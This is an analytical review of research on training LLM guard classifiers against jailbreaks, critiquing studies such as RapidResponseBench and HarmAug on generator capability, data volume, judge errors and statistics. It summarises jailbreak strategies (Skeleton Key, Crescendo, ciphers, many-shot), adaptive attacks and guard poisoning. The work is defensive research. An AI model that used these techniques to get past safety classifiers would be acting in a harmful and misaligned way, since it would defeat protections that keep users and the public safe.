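An in-distribution test uses new prompts that follow strategies the guard saw in training, such as fresh stories in the broadcaster's case. An out-of-distribution test uses unseen variants or strategies, such as the Welsh stories or a trick with no story at all. A guard can do well on in-distribution tests by recognising a generator's habits, so a developer who expects attackers to change tactics needs both. Peng and colleagues report both. Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 attempts built with techniques they had excluded when rewording the training data, including some entirely new jailbreaks.

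Developers of public guard models rarely publish their full training sets, so it is hard for outsiders to know which attacks are unfamiliar to a guard. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (November 2025) therefore wrote 145 new prompts and tested ten guards on these and 1,300 prompts from public datasets. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guard overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

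Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have overfitted to public benchmarks, or even been trained on some of the test prompts, but says the data cannot prove this. The public set also has a much larger share of harmless prompts, about 500 of 1,300 compared with 10 of 145 in the new set. A guard that lets nearly everything through therefore gets a much higher score on the public set than on the new one, even if it is no worse at spotting new attacks. The last two columns show approximate accuracy on harmful prompts alone for four of the guards, calculated from Young's totals. The ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

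| Guard | All public | All new | Harmful public | Harmful new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's fall is real, but LlamaGuard-3-8B's apparent fall of 26 points comes almost entirely from the different mixture of prompts, because it caught about a fifth of the harmful ones in each set. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which Young recommends as a guard that generalises well, caught only about half of the attacks in each set and refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts.

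The new prompts may also be harder for reasons other than being new. Many present a request as business or research and never state a harmful purpose, whereas many public prompts state one. One printed example asks about defences against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access), and letting it through may be correct. Young acknowledges that the choice of attacks may favour styles expected to succeed, and gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the new set. These problems could explain some of Qwen3Guard's drop of more than 50 points, but probably not most of it.

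### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test set, even an unfamiliar one, tests each attack only once, but a real attacker can revise a refused prompt and try again. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes an imbalance in which the attacker learns about the guard with every attempt while the guard learns nothing. In its tests, two automated attacks that revise their prompts defeated both a system protected by Llama Guard 3 and one protected by safety rules retrieved from a memory.

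An average ASR is a poor measure of the risk from such an attacker. A rate of 4.4% could mean that every attack works about one time in 23, or that 44 attacks in a thousand work every time and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who finds one of the 44 can keep using it.

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), some prompt injection defenses with low attack success rates on fixed attacks had rates of up to 50% against attacks that adapted to them. Part of the difference comes from case selection, because the fixed test used 420 cases while the adaptive test used 40 chosen because they were vulnerable. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports breaking 12 published defenses with adaptive attacks and argues that a thorough evaluation should also include human attackers.

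Human attackers can invent strategies that no test set contains, and they work towards a goal. Cunningham and colleagues offered to pay people who could get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They tested four systems in similar ways. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, described in January 2026. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

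| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The rates fall with each row of the table, but the counts are small. If the separate classifiers and the final system were equally robust, and each vulnerability was found independently, the final system would still have at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time, because it faced fewer attempts. For the single classifier in the second row, the corresponding chance of two or fewer out of 15 is about 25%. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and payments as testing went on.

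Failure to find a universal jailbreak is also limited evidence of robustness. No participant in the paid programme found one that got fully detailed answers from the two-stage version, but expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Human testing is too slow and expensive to repeat for every candidate generator. It also produces too few successful attacks to distinguish two guards that differ only slightly in robustness. A sensible approach is to compare the guards on a fixed set of attacks, then have people attack the one that performs best.

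### Errors by the judge

With thousands of replies to grade for harmfulness, evaluators usually use a language model, and attackers can exploit its mistakes. In Sharma and colleagues' first paid programme, the most successful participants mostly exploited the grading rather than getting past the classifiers. They rephrased questions until they were nearly harmless, or obtained very long replies that scored points through length.

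Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of judge errors. Let α be the true ASR, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge correctly flags, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. On average, the measured rate is

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On one system's replies, the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%, which gives a measured ASR of 46%. On the other's, it has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, which gives a measured ASR of 60%. The measured ASRs differ by 14 points even though the systems are equally safe. The same problem could affect a comparison of guards if one of them lets through replies of a kind that the judge tends to misclassify.

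When successful attacks are rare, the judge's false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose 1,000 replies get past a guard and ten are harmful. A judge that catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of the others will report about 29 successes. If a better guard stops five of the ten harmful replies and nothing else, the judge will report about 24, a drop of only about a sixth even though the true number has halved.

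*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for replies to attacks on four open models and compared them with the verdicts of four widely used judges. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. Averaging several judges' verdicts didn't solve the problem, because the judges often made the same mistakes.

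That result needs care because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. They agreed with that judge about 22% of the time. Plain refusals, which any judge can recognise, were mostly missing from the sample, so the same judges would look much better on ordinary test output. But an ASR counts only the flagged replies. The researchers corrected for the errors by multiplying each ASR by the judge's precision. In one case, the attack with the highest measured ASR had the lowest after correction. That attack makes many attempts, which gives the judge more chances to flag a harmless reply.

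A developer can do something similar at modest cost by having people label two random samples for each guard, one of replies the judge flagged and one of replies it passed. An automated grader can also refuse to grade, as happened in Anthropic's public challenge with about 1% of submissions overall and 10% for one question. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes. That figure excludes replies that were graded wrongly.

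### Different replies to the same prompt

Language models' replies are usually partly random, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the next try. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (June 2025) measured this effect by sending 10,329 attack prompts to 20 open models and collecting ten replies to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

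For most prompts, all ten replies got the same score. But for about a quarter, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.75, and for nearly one in five they ranged from 0 to 1. Some of this variation may come from the judge. Angell and colleagues also found that weaker judges tended to count any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, even if it contained nothing harmful.

They summarise the ten scores by their mean and maximum. The mean measures how reliably an attack works, and the maximum is the worst result. An attack that scores 1 once and 0 nine times has a mean of 0.1 and a maximum of 1, and a tester who collects only one reply would usually record it as harmless. The mean is the natural choice for comparing two guards, though the maximum is closer to what a patient attacker can achieve. Either works as long as both guards get the same number of tries.

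### How many attempts a comparison needs

Suppose a guard trained on a cheap generator's attacks has an ASR of 2.2%, and one trained on an expensive generator's attacks has 1.3%. The relative reduction is about 40%, which may be worth paying for, but with few attempts it could easily be luck. A standard formula gives the number of attempts needed for each guard:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

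Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, so equally good guards would appear different 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With p₁ = 0.022 and p₂ = 0.013, the bracket is 0.0343 and the squared difference is 0.000081, so n is about 3,300 attempts per guard. Roughly 73 of those attempts would be expected to succeed against one guard and 43 against the other. With 1,000 attempts each, the expected counts are 22 and 13, and the chance of detecting the difference is only about one in three.

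The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but they seldom are. Ten replies to one prompt tend to succeed or fail together, and so do a hundred variants of one strategy. If a test uses m attempts per prompt and their results have a correlation of r, the number of attempts needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten replies per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so 3,300 attempts give only as much information as 600 independent ones. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's 10,000 attacks. If they were independent, the 4.4% would be within about 0.4 points of the true rate, but they cover only ten forbidden questions, so the uncertainty about other questions is much larger.

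Testing both guards on the same attacks can reduce the number of attacks needed. Only attacks that beat just one of the guards help to tell them apart. If b attacks beat only the first guard and c beat only the second, the statistic for McNemar's test, which Young used to compare guards, is (b − c)² ÷ (b + c). A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose that 1.2% of attacks beat only the cheap generator's guard, 0.3% beat only the expensive one's, and 1% beat both. The ASRs are again 2.2% and 1.3%, but about 1,450 independent attacks, each tried on both guards, are enough for 80% power.

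Running more test attacks doesn't remove the randomness in training. Two guards trained on the same data will differ somewhat if the examples arrive in a different order, and a generator asked for another thousand attacks will produce different ones. If such repeats typically differ by half a percentage point in ASR, a gap of 0.9 points between one guard from each generator is weak evidence about the generators, even after a million test attacks. The tester would have to generate several training sets with each generator, train a guard on each set, and check whether guards from different generators differ more than guards from the same one.

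## An experiment that varied both generator and volume

In a November 2024 study, Peng and colleagues varied the generator in one set of runs and the number of synthetic attacks in another. Both sets used the same test attacks and scoring, so readers can compare the two effects directly. Adding synthetic attacks lowered the attack success rate (ASR) far more than upgrading the generator did. But the volume runs started with no synthetic attacks, while the generator runs started with a small model that already wrote useful ones. The results therefore don't show how much a developer with a thousand synthetic attacks would gain from another thousand.

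### The benchmark

The study's main purpose was to test "rapid response," not to compare generators. In rapid response, a developer watches for new jailbreaks and blocks each new kind soon after it appears. Peng and colleagues proposed this approach because they doubted that developers could soon build a system that resists every jailbreak, since attackers had publicly broken even state-of-the-art defenses within hours of release. To test it, they built RapidResponseBench, a public benchmark that gives a defense a few successful attacks and then measures how many new ones succeed.

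The benchmark uses six attack strategies. Each has an unseen variant, which simulates an attacker adapting a known strategy after the developer has responded to it.

| Strategy | General idea | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second language model keeps revising a request until the target model answers | Some words are also translated, misspelled or garbled |
| ReNeLLM | The request is hidden in an ordinary task, such as completing a table or some code | A different kind of task |
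| Skeleton Key | The prompt asks the target model to loosen its rules | A further instruction pushing the same way |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | The prompt contains many examples of a model giving harmful answers | More examples |
| Crescendo | The conversation leads up to the request over several turns | The user's messages are also encoded |
| Cipher | The request is written in code | A different code |

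Peng and colleagues took 300 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and split them into three sets of 100. They ran all six strategies on each set. The first set produced attacks for training, the second for the in-distribution test, and the third for the out-of-distribution test, which used the unseen variants. No request appears in more than one set, so a guard cannot do well by memorising the topics it saw in training.

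The team protected OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. Each target model had Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 2 as its guard, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model acted as the judge. Many-shot jailbreaking never worked on GPT-4o, so they left it out when testing that model. By my count, that leaves about 3,400 test attacks across the three target models and both test sets.

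In the runs that compare generators and volumes, the defense had only one successful jailbreak per strategy to work from. The generator received that jailbreak and a different harmful request, summarised the strategy, then wrote a new attack of the same kind. By default, the generator was Llama 3.1 70B and made 1,000 attempts per strategy, spread evenly over the harmful requests.

These attempts produced about 6,000 training attacks for two of the target models and about 5,000 for GPT-4o. Six strategies with 1,000 attempts each make 6,000, so the team seems to have kept nearly everything the generator wrote, including the failures, and this affects how to read the comparison of generators.

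### Five ways to use the synthetic attacks

Peng and colleagues gave the same kind of synthetic data to five defenses, only one of which retrains the guard.

- **Guard fine-tuning** continues the guard's training on the attacks and harmless prompts, adjusting a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones alone.
- **Regex** has Claude 3.5 Sonnet write text patterns that match the attacks. The system blocks any prompt that fits one of them.
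- **Embedding** turns each prompt into a list of numbers with a small fixed model, then trains a simple classifier on those numbers.
- **Guard few-shot** leaves the guard untrained, but finds the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt and shows them to the guard as examples.
- **Defense prompt** has Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a short reminder about safety, which the system attaches to the user's prompt before the target model reads it.

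Guard fine-tuning worked best. With one observed jailbreak per strategy, it cut average ASR by 99.6% on the in-distribution test and by 93.6% on the out-of-distribution test. Regex also worked well on in-distribution attacks but lost much more of its effect on the unseen variants than fine-tuning did, as expected of a method that matches wording.

All five defenses refused more harmless prompts than the original system did, and guard fine-tuning added the fewest refusals. Peng and colleagues caution that part of guard fine-tuning's advantage may come from the choice of test. The harmless prompts for both training and testing came from WildChat, which Llama Guard 2 had probably not trained on before, so fine-tuning trained the guard on the same kind of harmless prompt that the test used. The training set also had no deliberately written hard negatives. In the broadcaster example, this is like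 training the guard on a thousand story prompts asking for quiz answers and few, if any, innocent requests for a story about a quizmaster. Such a guard could rarely refuse harmless WildChat prompts and still block many of those innocent requests.

### Changing the generator

To measure the effect of capability, Peng and colleagues repeated the process with each of their generators, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, and averaged ASR across both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests.

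Under guard fine-tuning, the strongest generator led to an ASR about 40% lower than the weakest did. This is a relative reduction, so an ASR of 10% would fall to 6%. However, at least one step up in the generator's MMLU score left ASR unchanged or raised it. The other four defenses gained little from a more capable generator.

The design of the other defenses may explain why they gained so little. Regex and defense prompt both rely on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to identify what the attacks have in common, whichever model wrote them. Guard few-shot can use only five examples at a time. The embedding defense reduces each prompt to a fixed-length list of numbers, which probably loses many of the details that a better generator would get right. Fine-tuning is the only one of the five that changes how the guard itself processes a prompt, so it could benefit most from better examples. The study did not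 test this explanation.

Peng and colleagues suggest that the mixed results may come partly from similarity to the original attacker, diversity and harmlessness training, which an MMLU score doesn't measure. Similarity could matter because PAIR and Crescendo both use a language model as the attacker. If the generator and the attacker come from the same family, the training attacks may share the test attacks' phrasing, which would improve the guard's test results for a reason unrelated to the generator's general ability. A developer who faces human attackers would not get the same benefit.

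Diversity could matter too, since a model with a high exam score may still keep writing the same few scenarios. Peng and colleagues took steps to stop their generators from refusing, but a model with harmlessness training can comply while weakening the request. Any of these could make a stronger generator produce a worse training set, which would explain the uneven trend. The study did not measure them separately.

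Peng and colleagues also give two examples of failures by the default generator. For the cipher strategy, the generator was supposed to write a coded request for help breaking into a network. The code was readable, but it decoded to a muddled question about making access secure. For Skeleton Key, the generator kept the instruction to loosen the rules but replaced a request about explosives with one for a device to warn neighbours in an emergency. They don't report how often such failures occurred.

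In both cases the generator kept the strategy but left out the harmful request. The guard still trained on these prompts as attacks. That might help it recognise the strategy, since few honest users write to a chatbot in number codes. It might also teach the guard to block harmless requests that look unusual.

The team fixed the number of attempts, not the number of faithful variants, so the comparison of generators partly measures volume. Suppose the strongest generator writes faithful variants 90% of the time and the weakest 45% of the time (both figures are invented). With 1,000 attempts per strategy, the guard trained on the strongest generator's output gets 900 good examples and 100 bad ones, while the guard trained on the weakest's gets 450 good and 550 bad. Some of the 40% reduction could come from that difference alone. Doubling the weakest generator's attempts and filtering out unfaithful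 variants would remove the difference.

### Changing the number of variants

In the other set of runs, Peng and colleagues increased the number of attempts per strategy from 0 to 1,000. They don't name the generator for these runs, but it was presumably the default 70-billion-parameter model. Every guard trained for the same number of steps because the team repeated the smaller training sets. With 0 attempts, the guard saw each observed jailbreak about a thousand times and no variants.

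With guard fine-tuning, the average ASR fell from 12% without variants to about 1.3% with the most variants. The ASRs for regex and embedding roughly halved. Defense prompt started with a lower ASR than guard fine-tuning and regex, but it barely improved and ended with a higher ASR than guard fine-tuning. So the best defense depends on whether a developer has only the observed jailbreaks or can also generate a thousand variants of each.

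Repeating the data rules out longer training as an explanation, but it also means that the guard without variants trained for about 375 steps on only six different attacks, which it is likely to have memorised. A sensible engineer with no variants would stop much sooner, and the resulting guard might do better than 12%. If so, the fall from 12% to 1.3% exaggerates how much the variants improve on good practice without them. The study doesn't include a guard trained on the six attacks for a shorter time.

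The published reductions also allow a rough estimate of which attacks still succeeded after retraining. Assume that in-distribution and out-of-distribution attacks had the same ASR, x, on the original system. Guard fine-tuning left 0.4% of the first rate and 6.4% of the second, and the two averaged about 1.3%:

x × (0.004 + 0.064) ÷ 2 = 1.3%

This gives an original ASR of about 38%. After fine-tuning, the rate would be about 0.15% on in-distribution attacks and 2.4% on the unseen variants. The assumption of equal starting rates may be wrong, but it is fairly safe to conclude that nearly all the attacks that still got through were unseen variants. If the argument for quality is right, a stronger generator should also help most on those attacks. Peng and colleagues report only the combined average for these runs, so we can't tell from their text whether the gain appeared there.

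### Comparing the two effects

A 40% reduction divides ASR by about 1.7, while a fall from 12% to 1.3% divides it by about 9. Volume therefore appears to have mattered far more than capability.

Peng and colleagues write in their abstract that the quality of the generator and the number of examples both play a key role. In their introduction, however, they say that a more capable generator brings "only modest gains" while more examples have a "dramatic positive impact". The introduction is closer to the results. The 40% reduction from a more capable generator is useful to someone who fine-tunes a guard, but the other four defenses benefited little, and the reduction from more examples was ninefold.

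Even so, the two comparisons are not equivalent. The generator runs compare a small model with a very large one, either of which a developer might actually choose. The volume runs compare generating a thousand variants with generating none. An equivalent test of capability would start with a generator so bad that its output was useless, which would presumably leave ASR near 12%.

Peng and colleagues don't state the ASR for each generator in the text. If the strongest generator's guard had an ASR of about 1.3%, the weakest generator's guard would have had one of about 2.2%. A thousand variants from the weakest generator, an 8-billion-parameter model, would then have lowered ASR from 12% to 2.2%, and upgrading to the strongest would have lowered it by another 0.9 points. On these figures, the weakest generator's variants would account for more than nine-tenths of the total improvement. That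 is a good reason to generate some synthetic attacks with whatever model is available, but it doesn't show whether the next improvement should come from more attacks or a better generator.

### The value of the next variant

A developer deciding what to do next needs to know how ASR changes near the number of variants already in use. Peng and colleagues plot ASR at several volumes, but their text gives numbers only for 0 and 1,000 variants. Very different paths could connect those two values. The paths below are invented, except for their endpoints.

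| Assumed path | ASR with 100 variants | With 500 | With 1,000 | Reduction from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each variant removes the same number of points | 10.9% | 6.7% | 1.3% | 80% |
| Each doubling removes the same percentage | 2.7% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 20% |
| Nearly all of the fall comes from the first 100 variants | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% | Almost none |

The path in the first row is hard to believe, because it would bring ASR to zero after only about 120 more variants. The other two paths are plausible and lead to different decisions.

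In the second row, the guard's training data grows from one distinct attack per strategy, the observed jailbreak, to about a thousand, which is roughly ten doublings. If each doubling cuts ASR by a fifth, ten reduce it from 12% to 1.3%. A 40% reduction takes a little over two doublings, so a developer could match the upgrade from the weakest to the strongest generator by producing about five times as many variants. Doing this with the small generator would still be much cheaper, though the calculation assumes that its variants keep reducing ASR at the same rate.

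The two effects look less unequal when the capability result is also expressed per doubling. Going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters takes about 5.7 doublings, so a 40% reduction is about 9% per doubling of parameters, compared with 20% per doubling of variants. Much of the contrast between the factors of 1.7 and 9 arises because the team changed the number of variants over a wider range. The 9% is an average, since the trend was uneven.

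If the third row is closer to the truth, more variants from the same generator would be nearly useless after the first few hundred, and perhaps only a better generator would still help. The broadcaster, which already has a thousand story prompts in its training set, would be wrong to conclude from the ninefold reduction that it should generate ten thousand.

Peng and colleagues write that guard fine-tuning improved as the number of variants increased, and that it benefited most from additional resources. This is some evidence that improvement doesn't stop completely after the first hundred variants, but it doesn't show how quickly performance improves at the upper end. The benchmark's code, including the plotting code, is public, so another team could measure that rate and test more than 1,000 variants.

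Such a team would ideally vary both the generator and the number of variants. The study has results for guards trained on many variants from a weak generator, many from a strong one, and none, but not for, say, 5,000 variants from the 8-billion-parameter generator or 100 from the 405-billion-parameter one. The effects of generator and volume could interact. A weak generator might run out of new scenarios early, so that its curve flattens while the strong generator's continues to fall. The strong generator would then have little advantage at 100 variants and a large one at 10,000. Or the strong generator might cover the important scenarios in its first 100 variants, and the weak one might catch up later.

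### How certain the two results are

Chance in the choice of test attacks can't plausibly explain the volume result. With about 3,400 test attacks, an ASR of 12% means roughly 410 succeeded, and an ASR of 1.3% means roughly 44 did.

The capability result is less certain. If the ASRs were 2.2% and 1.3%, about 75 attacks succeeded against one guard and 44 against the other. That difference is close to the smallest that a test of this size could reliably detect even if the attacks were independent, and they aren't, because they reuse the same 200 harmful requests across strategies and target models. Peng and colleagues report no error bars and don't describe generating more than one training set per generator. A second set from either model could have made the 40% difference noticeably larger or smaller. The differences between neighbouring generators must be even smaller on average, so the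 uneven steps may be noise rather than effects of similarity, diversity or refusals.

Differences in the benign refusal rate could also have affected both sets of runs. The team used the training prompts to adjust each fine-tuned guard's threshold to keep the old refusal rate, but a guard may perform better on those prompts than on new ones. The team discusses only ASR when comparing generators and volumes, so a guard that seems slightly more robust might just refuse slightly more often. Such a difference in refusals might account for part of a 40% effect, though it could hardly hide a ninefold one.

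The study also used only generators available in 2024, to imitate attacks of that period. Today's small models may write better variants than the weakest of those generators did, which would reduce a large generator's advantage on the same six strategies. But newer strategies may be harder to imitate, which would increase that advantage.

### Later uses of the method

Nobody seems to have published a replication of either the generator or the volume comparison. Anthropic's May 2025 test, described earlier, applied the method to attacks written by people and also found a large fall in ASR, but it did not compare generators or volumes.

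Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, reused the pipeline with newer models. They used Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, as the guard and Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3, in the smaller Flash and larger Pro versions, as generators. They mainly studied how an attacker could corrupt the retrained guard by submitting doctored jailbreaks, and in their main results they did not compare how useful the generators are for an ordinary defense.

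Setups described as the same method can differ widely. Peng and colleagues started from six observed jailbreaks and wrote about a thousand variants of each. Huang and colleagues started from 900, with 300 for each of three strategies, and wrote about three variants of each, for a total of roughly 3,000, so real attacks already supplied much of the variety in their set. The ninefold reduction from adding variants applies to a developer who has seen one example of each strategy, and there is no reason to expect the same factor for one who has seen 300.

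Huang and colleagues also report that GPT and Claude models refused to write the variants, while Gemini wrote them because its safety filters are adjustable. They chose their generator partly for that reason. This supports the suggestion by Peng and colleagues that harmlessness training affects a generator's usefulness. It also means a developer may be unable to use the most capable model available.

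*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has updated the guard model of Sangfor Technologies, a security company, since April 2026. When staff confirm a new kind of jailbreak, they supply a description and at least 30 examples. The system then uses GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1 to produce about 4,000 training items, half harmful and half harmless. Ming and colleagues say they mix the models to make the items more varied and to avoid the refusals that a single model gives for some requests. These reasons match two of the influences that Peng and colleagues proposed.

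The Sangfor system also guards against failures like the one shown in Peng and colleagues' paper, in which the harmful request disappeared. A model works out rewriting rules from examples, and the system applies those rules to requests already labeled harmful or harmless, rather than having a generator invent a whole attack from an example. A separate check then tests whether each rewritten request still fits its label, and the system retries any that don't. Its generators have an easier task than those in the 2024 study, so a very capable model may offer less of an advantage.

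Ming and colleagues report that the company's guard, with only 1.7 billion parameters, adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, and that the system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months without staff taking over. The system differs from the 2024 pipeline in several ways, including the number of real examples, the mixture of generators and the label checks, so its overall success doesn't show how much any one of them contributed.

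## Experiments that changed only the generator

In *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024), the other main experiment of 2024, the smallest of six generators produced the best guard on one of two measures. The generators had 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the largest was the same size as Peng and colleagues' smallest. The two results are compatible, because capability could matter little below 8 billion parameters and more above it. The smallest generator's advantage is also less certain than it appears from the averages.

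### How HarmAug trains its guard

Lee and colleagues (ICLR 2025) wanted a guard small enough to run on a phone. They used distillation, which trains a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). The teacher was Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, and the student was DeBERTa, with 435 million. They had WildGuardMix, a public dataset of labelled prompts and replies, but its harmful requests were not varied enough for the student to learn well.

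To add variety, a generator writes a new one-sentence harmful request after being shown a few from the existing data. A second model writes a refusal, and a third writes a harmful reply. The request also goes into the training set with an empty reply, so that the student learns to judge requests on their own. Llama Guard 3 scores all three versions, and those scoring above 0.5 are labelled harmful. In the main experiment, 100,000 requests produced 300,000 training items.

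The student trains on these items and the original data together, minimising

loss = (1 − λ) × KL + λ × BCE

KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the student's loss on the labels. Lee and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which weights the two equally.

The generator has an easier task here than in Peng and colleagues' study because it writes short, direct requests and has no attack strategy to imitate. A stronger model therefore has less opportunity to do better. The resulting guard also learns little about disguised attacks. Its AUPRC on requests written in cipher was below 0.5, and it rose above 0.9 after Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the guard on 25 encoded requests and replies.

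Failed requests also do less damage here. Peng and colleagues labelled everything their generators wrote as an attack, but Llama Guard 3 can label a failed request as harmless. For example, one request printed in the paper asks for a story about the misuse of realistic AI avatars, with emphasis on the need for regulation. Llama Guard 3 gave it a harmfulness score of 0.002, so the student learned from it as a harmless example.

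### Six generators compared

Lee and colleagues tested the guards on four public datasets. OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat contain only prompts, while HarmBench and the test portion of WildGuardMix also contain replies. The table gives the average over the four datasets and three training runs, with the standard deviation between runs. They also tried two methods that don't prompt a modern language model. One randomly edits words in the existing data, such as by swapping in synonyms. The other trains GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write prompts that Llama Guard 3 scores as harmful.

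| Source of the added data | Parameters | Average AUPRC | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.796 ± 0.006 | 0.727 ± 0.006 |
| Random word edits | – | 0.816 ± 0.0004 | 0.713 ± 0.012 |
| GPT-2, trained for the task | 124 million | 0.805 ± 0.007 | 0.728 ± 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 8 billion | 0.812 ± 0.002 | 0.735 ± 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 8 billion | 0.819 ± 0.006 | 0.735 ± 0.005 |
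| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 0.821 ± 0.003 | 0.734 ± 0.016 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 | 7 billion | 0.821 ± 0.001 | 0.739 ± 0.004 |
| Phi-3.5 | 3.8 billion | 0.822 ± 0.003 | 0.730 ± 0.011 |
| Gemma 1.1 | 2 billion | 0.836 ± 0.006 | 0.736 ± 0.008 |

Ranked by the AUPRC of their guards, the six prompted generators fall in exact reverse order of size, with the smallest first. The pattern does not extend to GPT-2, which is far smaller than all six but produced a worse guard than any of them, possibly because it was used with a different method. The order by F1 is completely different, with the fine-tuned Llama 2 first and Gemma second.

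Lee and colleagues write that all six generators beat the other methods on average. This is true of F1, but on AUPRC the word edits beat Llama 3.1 base and came within about 0.006 of every other generator except Gemma. Most of these language models therefore helped a guard rank prompts little or no better than a word-swapping program did.

Gemma's requests don't look like a skilled attacker wrote them. Six of the 16 printed in the paper end by explaining why the request is harmful or offensive, which no real attacker would do.

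### Which gaps are larger than chance

The standard deviations give a rough test. With three runs per generator, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

√((s₁² + s₂²) ÷ 3)

where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. Gemma leads Phi-3.5 by 0.0139 in AUPRC, and the standard error is about 0.0037, so the lead is 3.8 standard errors. With so few runs, the usual 5% threshold is about 3.2 standard errors instead of 2. Gemma's lead passes, but it would fail if the test allowed for the fact that Gemma is the best of six.

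The four generators between 0.819 and 0.822 are indistinguishable. Llama 3.1 base is probably worse than three of them, by four or more standard errors, but it is only about two standard errors below Llama 3.1 Instruct. None of the differences in F1 between generators is convincing. Gemma trails the fine-tuned Llama 2 by 0.003, well within one standard error.

Even these tests may understate the uncertainty. The runs used different random seeds, but Lee and colleagues don't describe generating a new set of requests for each run. If they trained all three guards on the same requests, the standard deviations leave out how much a generator's requests vary from one set to the next.

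Gemma's lead also depends heavily on one test. Its guard has an AUPRC of 0.755 on ToxicChat, against 0.718 for Phi-3.5 and 0.659 for Llama 3.1 base. That test accounts for about two-thirds of Gemma's overall lead over Phi-3.5. On the other three tests, Gemma and Llama 3.1 base, the worst of the six overall, both average 0.863, while the remaining four average between 0.854 and 0.860.

ToxicChat's prompts come from real users, so a chatbot developer may reasonably care about it more than the other datasets. But an advantage on one dataset could come from a match in subject or style, and a developer with different users couldn't rely on that advantage.

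### What else differed between the generators

The models range from 2 to 8 billion parameters, which is only two doublings, compared with nearly six in Peng and colleagues' study. A small effect of size would be hard to see over this range, especially because almost every step up in size also changes the model family. Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi and Meta's Llama differ in training data and in how they respond to instructions.

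The two Llama 3.1 models are the closest to a controlled pair. They have the same size and initial training, but only the Instruct version was also trained to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. The guard trained on the Instruct version's output did better on ToxicChat (0.714 against 0.659), while the guard trained on the base version's output did better on OpenAI Moderation (0.874 against 0.855) and WildGuardMix (0.838 against 0.831). In this pair, at least, instruction training had no consistent effect.

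The fixed labeller may also hide differences between generators. Suppose the broadcaster used this method, and a strong generator wrote a story so subtle that the labeller missed its request for a quiz answer. The labeller would mark the story harmless, and the student would learn to let it through. A strong generator's best attacks could then make the student worse, while a weak generator's obvious ones would all get correct labels. Using one labeller for all six generators makes the comparison fair, but the result applies only to labellers of about the same ability.

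A more serious problem is that the paper doesn't state how many requests each generator supplied. Gemma's scores in the comparison are identical to its scores in the main experiment, which used 100,000 requests from Gemma. If the other generators supplied fewer, Gemma had an advantage, because Lee and colleagues' results show that volume matters.

They also used Gemma for all their other experiments. If they chose it because it scored best on these four tests, its lead probably includes some luck and would shrink on new tests.

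### Refusals and yield

Lee and colleagues measured how often harmlessness training stops a generator from writing harmful requests, using 10,000 attempts on Gemma. Gemma wrote a request 13% of the time when simply asked, 97% with a jailbreak technique, and 10% with another known technique. They identified refusals by matching typical phrases, so the figures count everything else Gemma wrote, including some harmless text.

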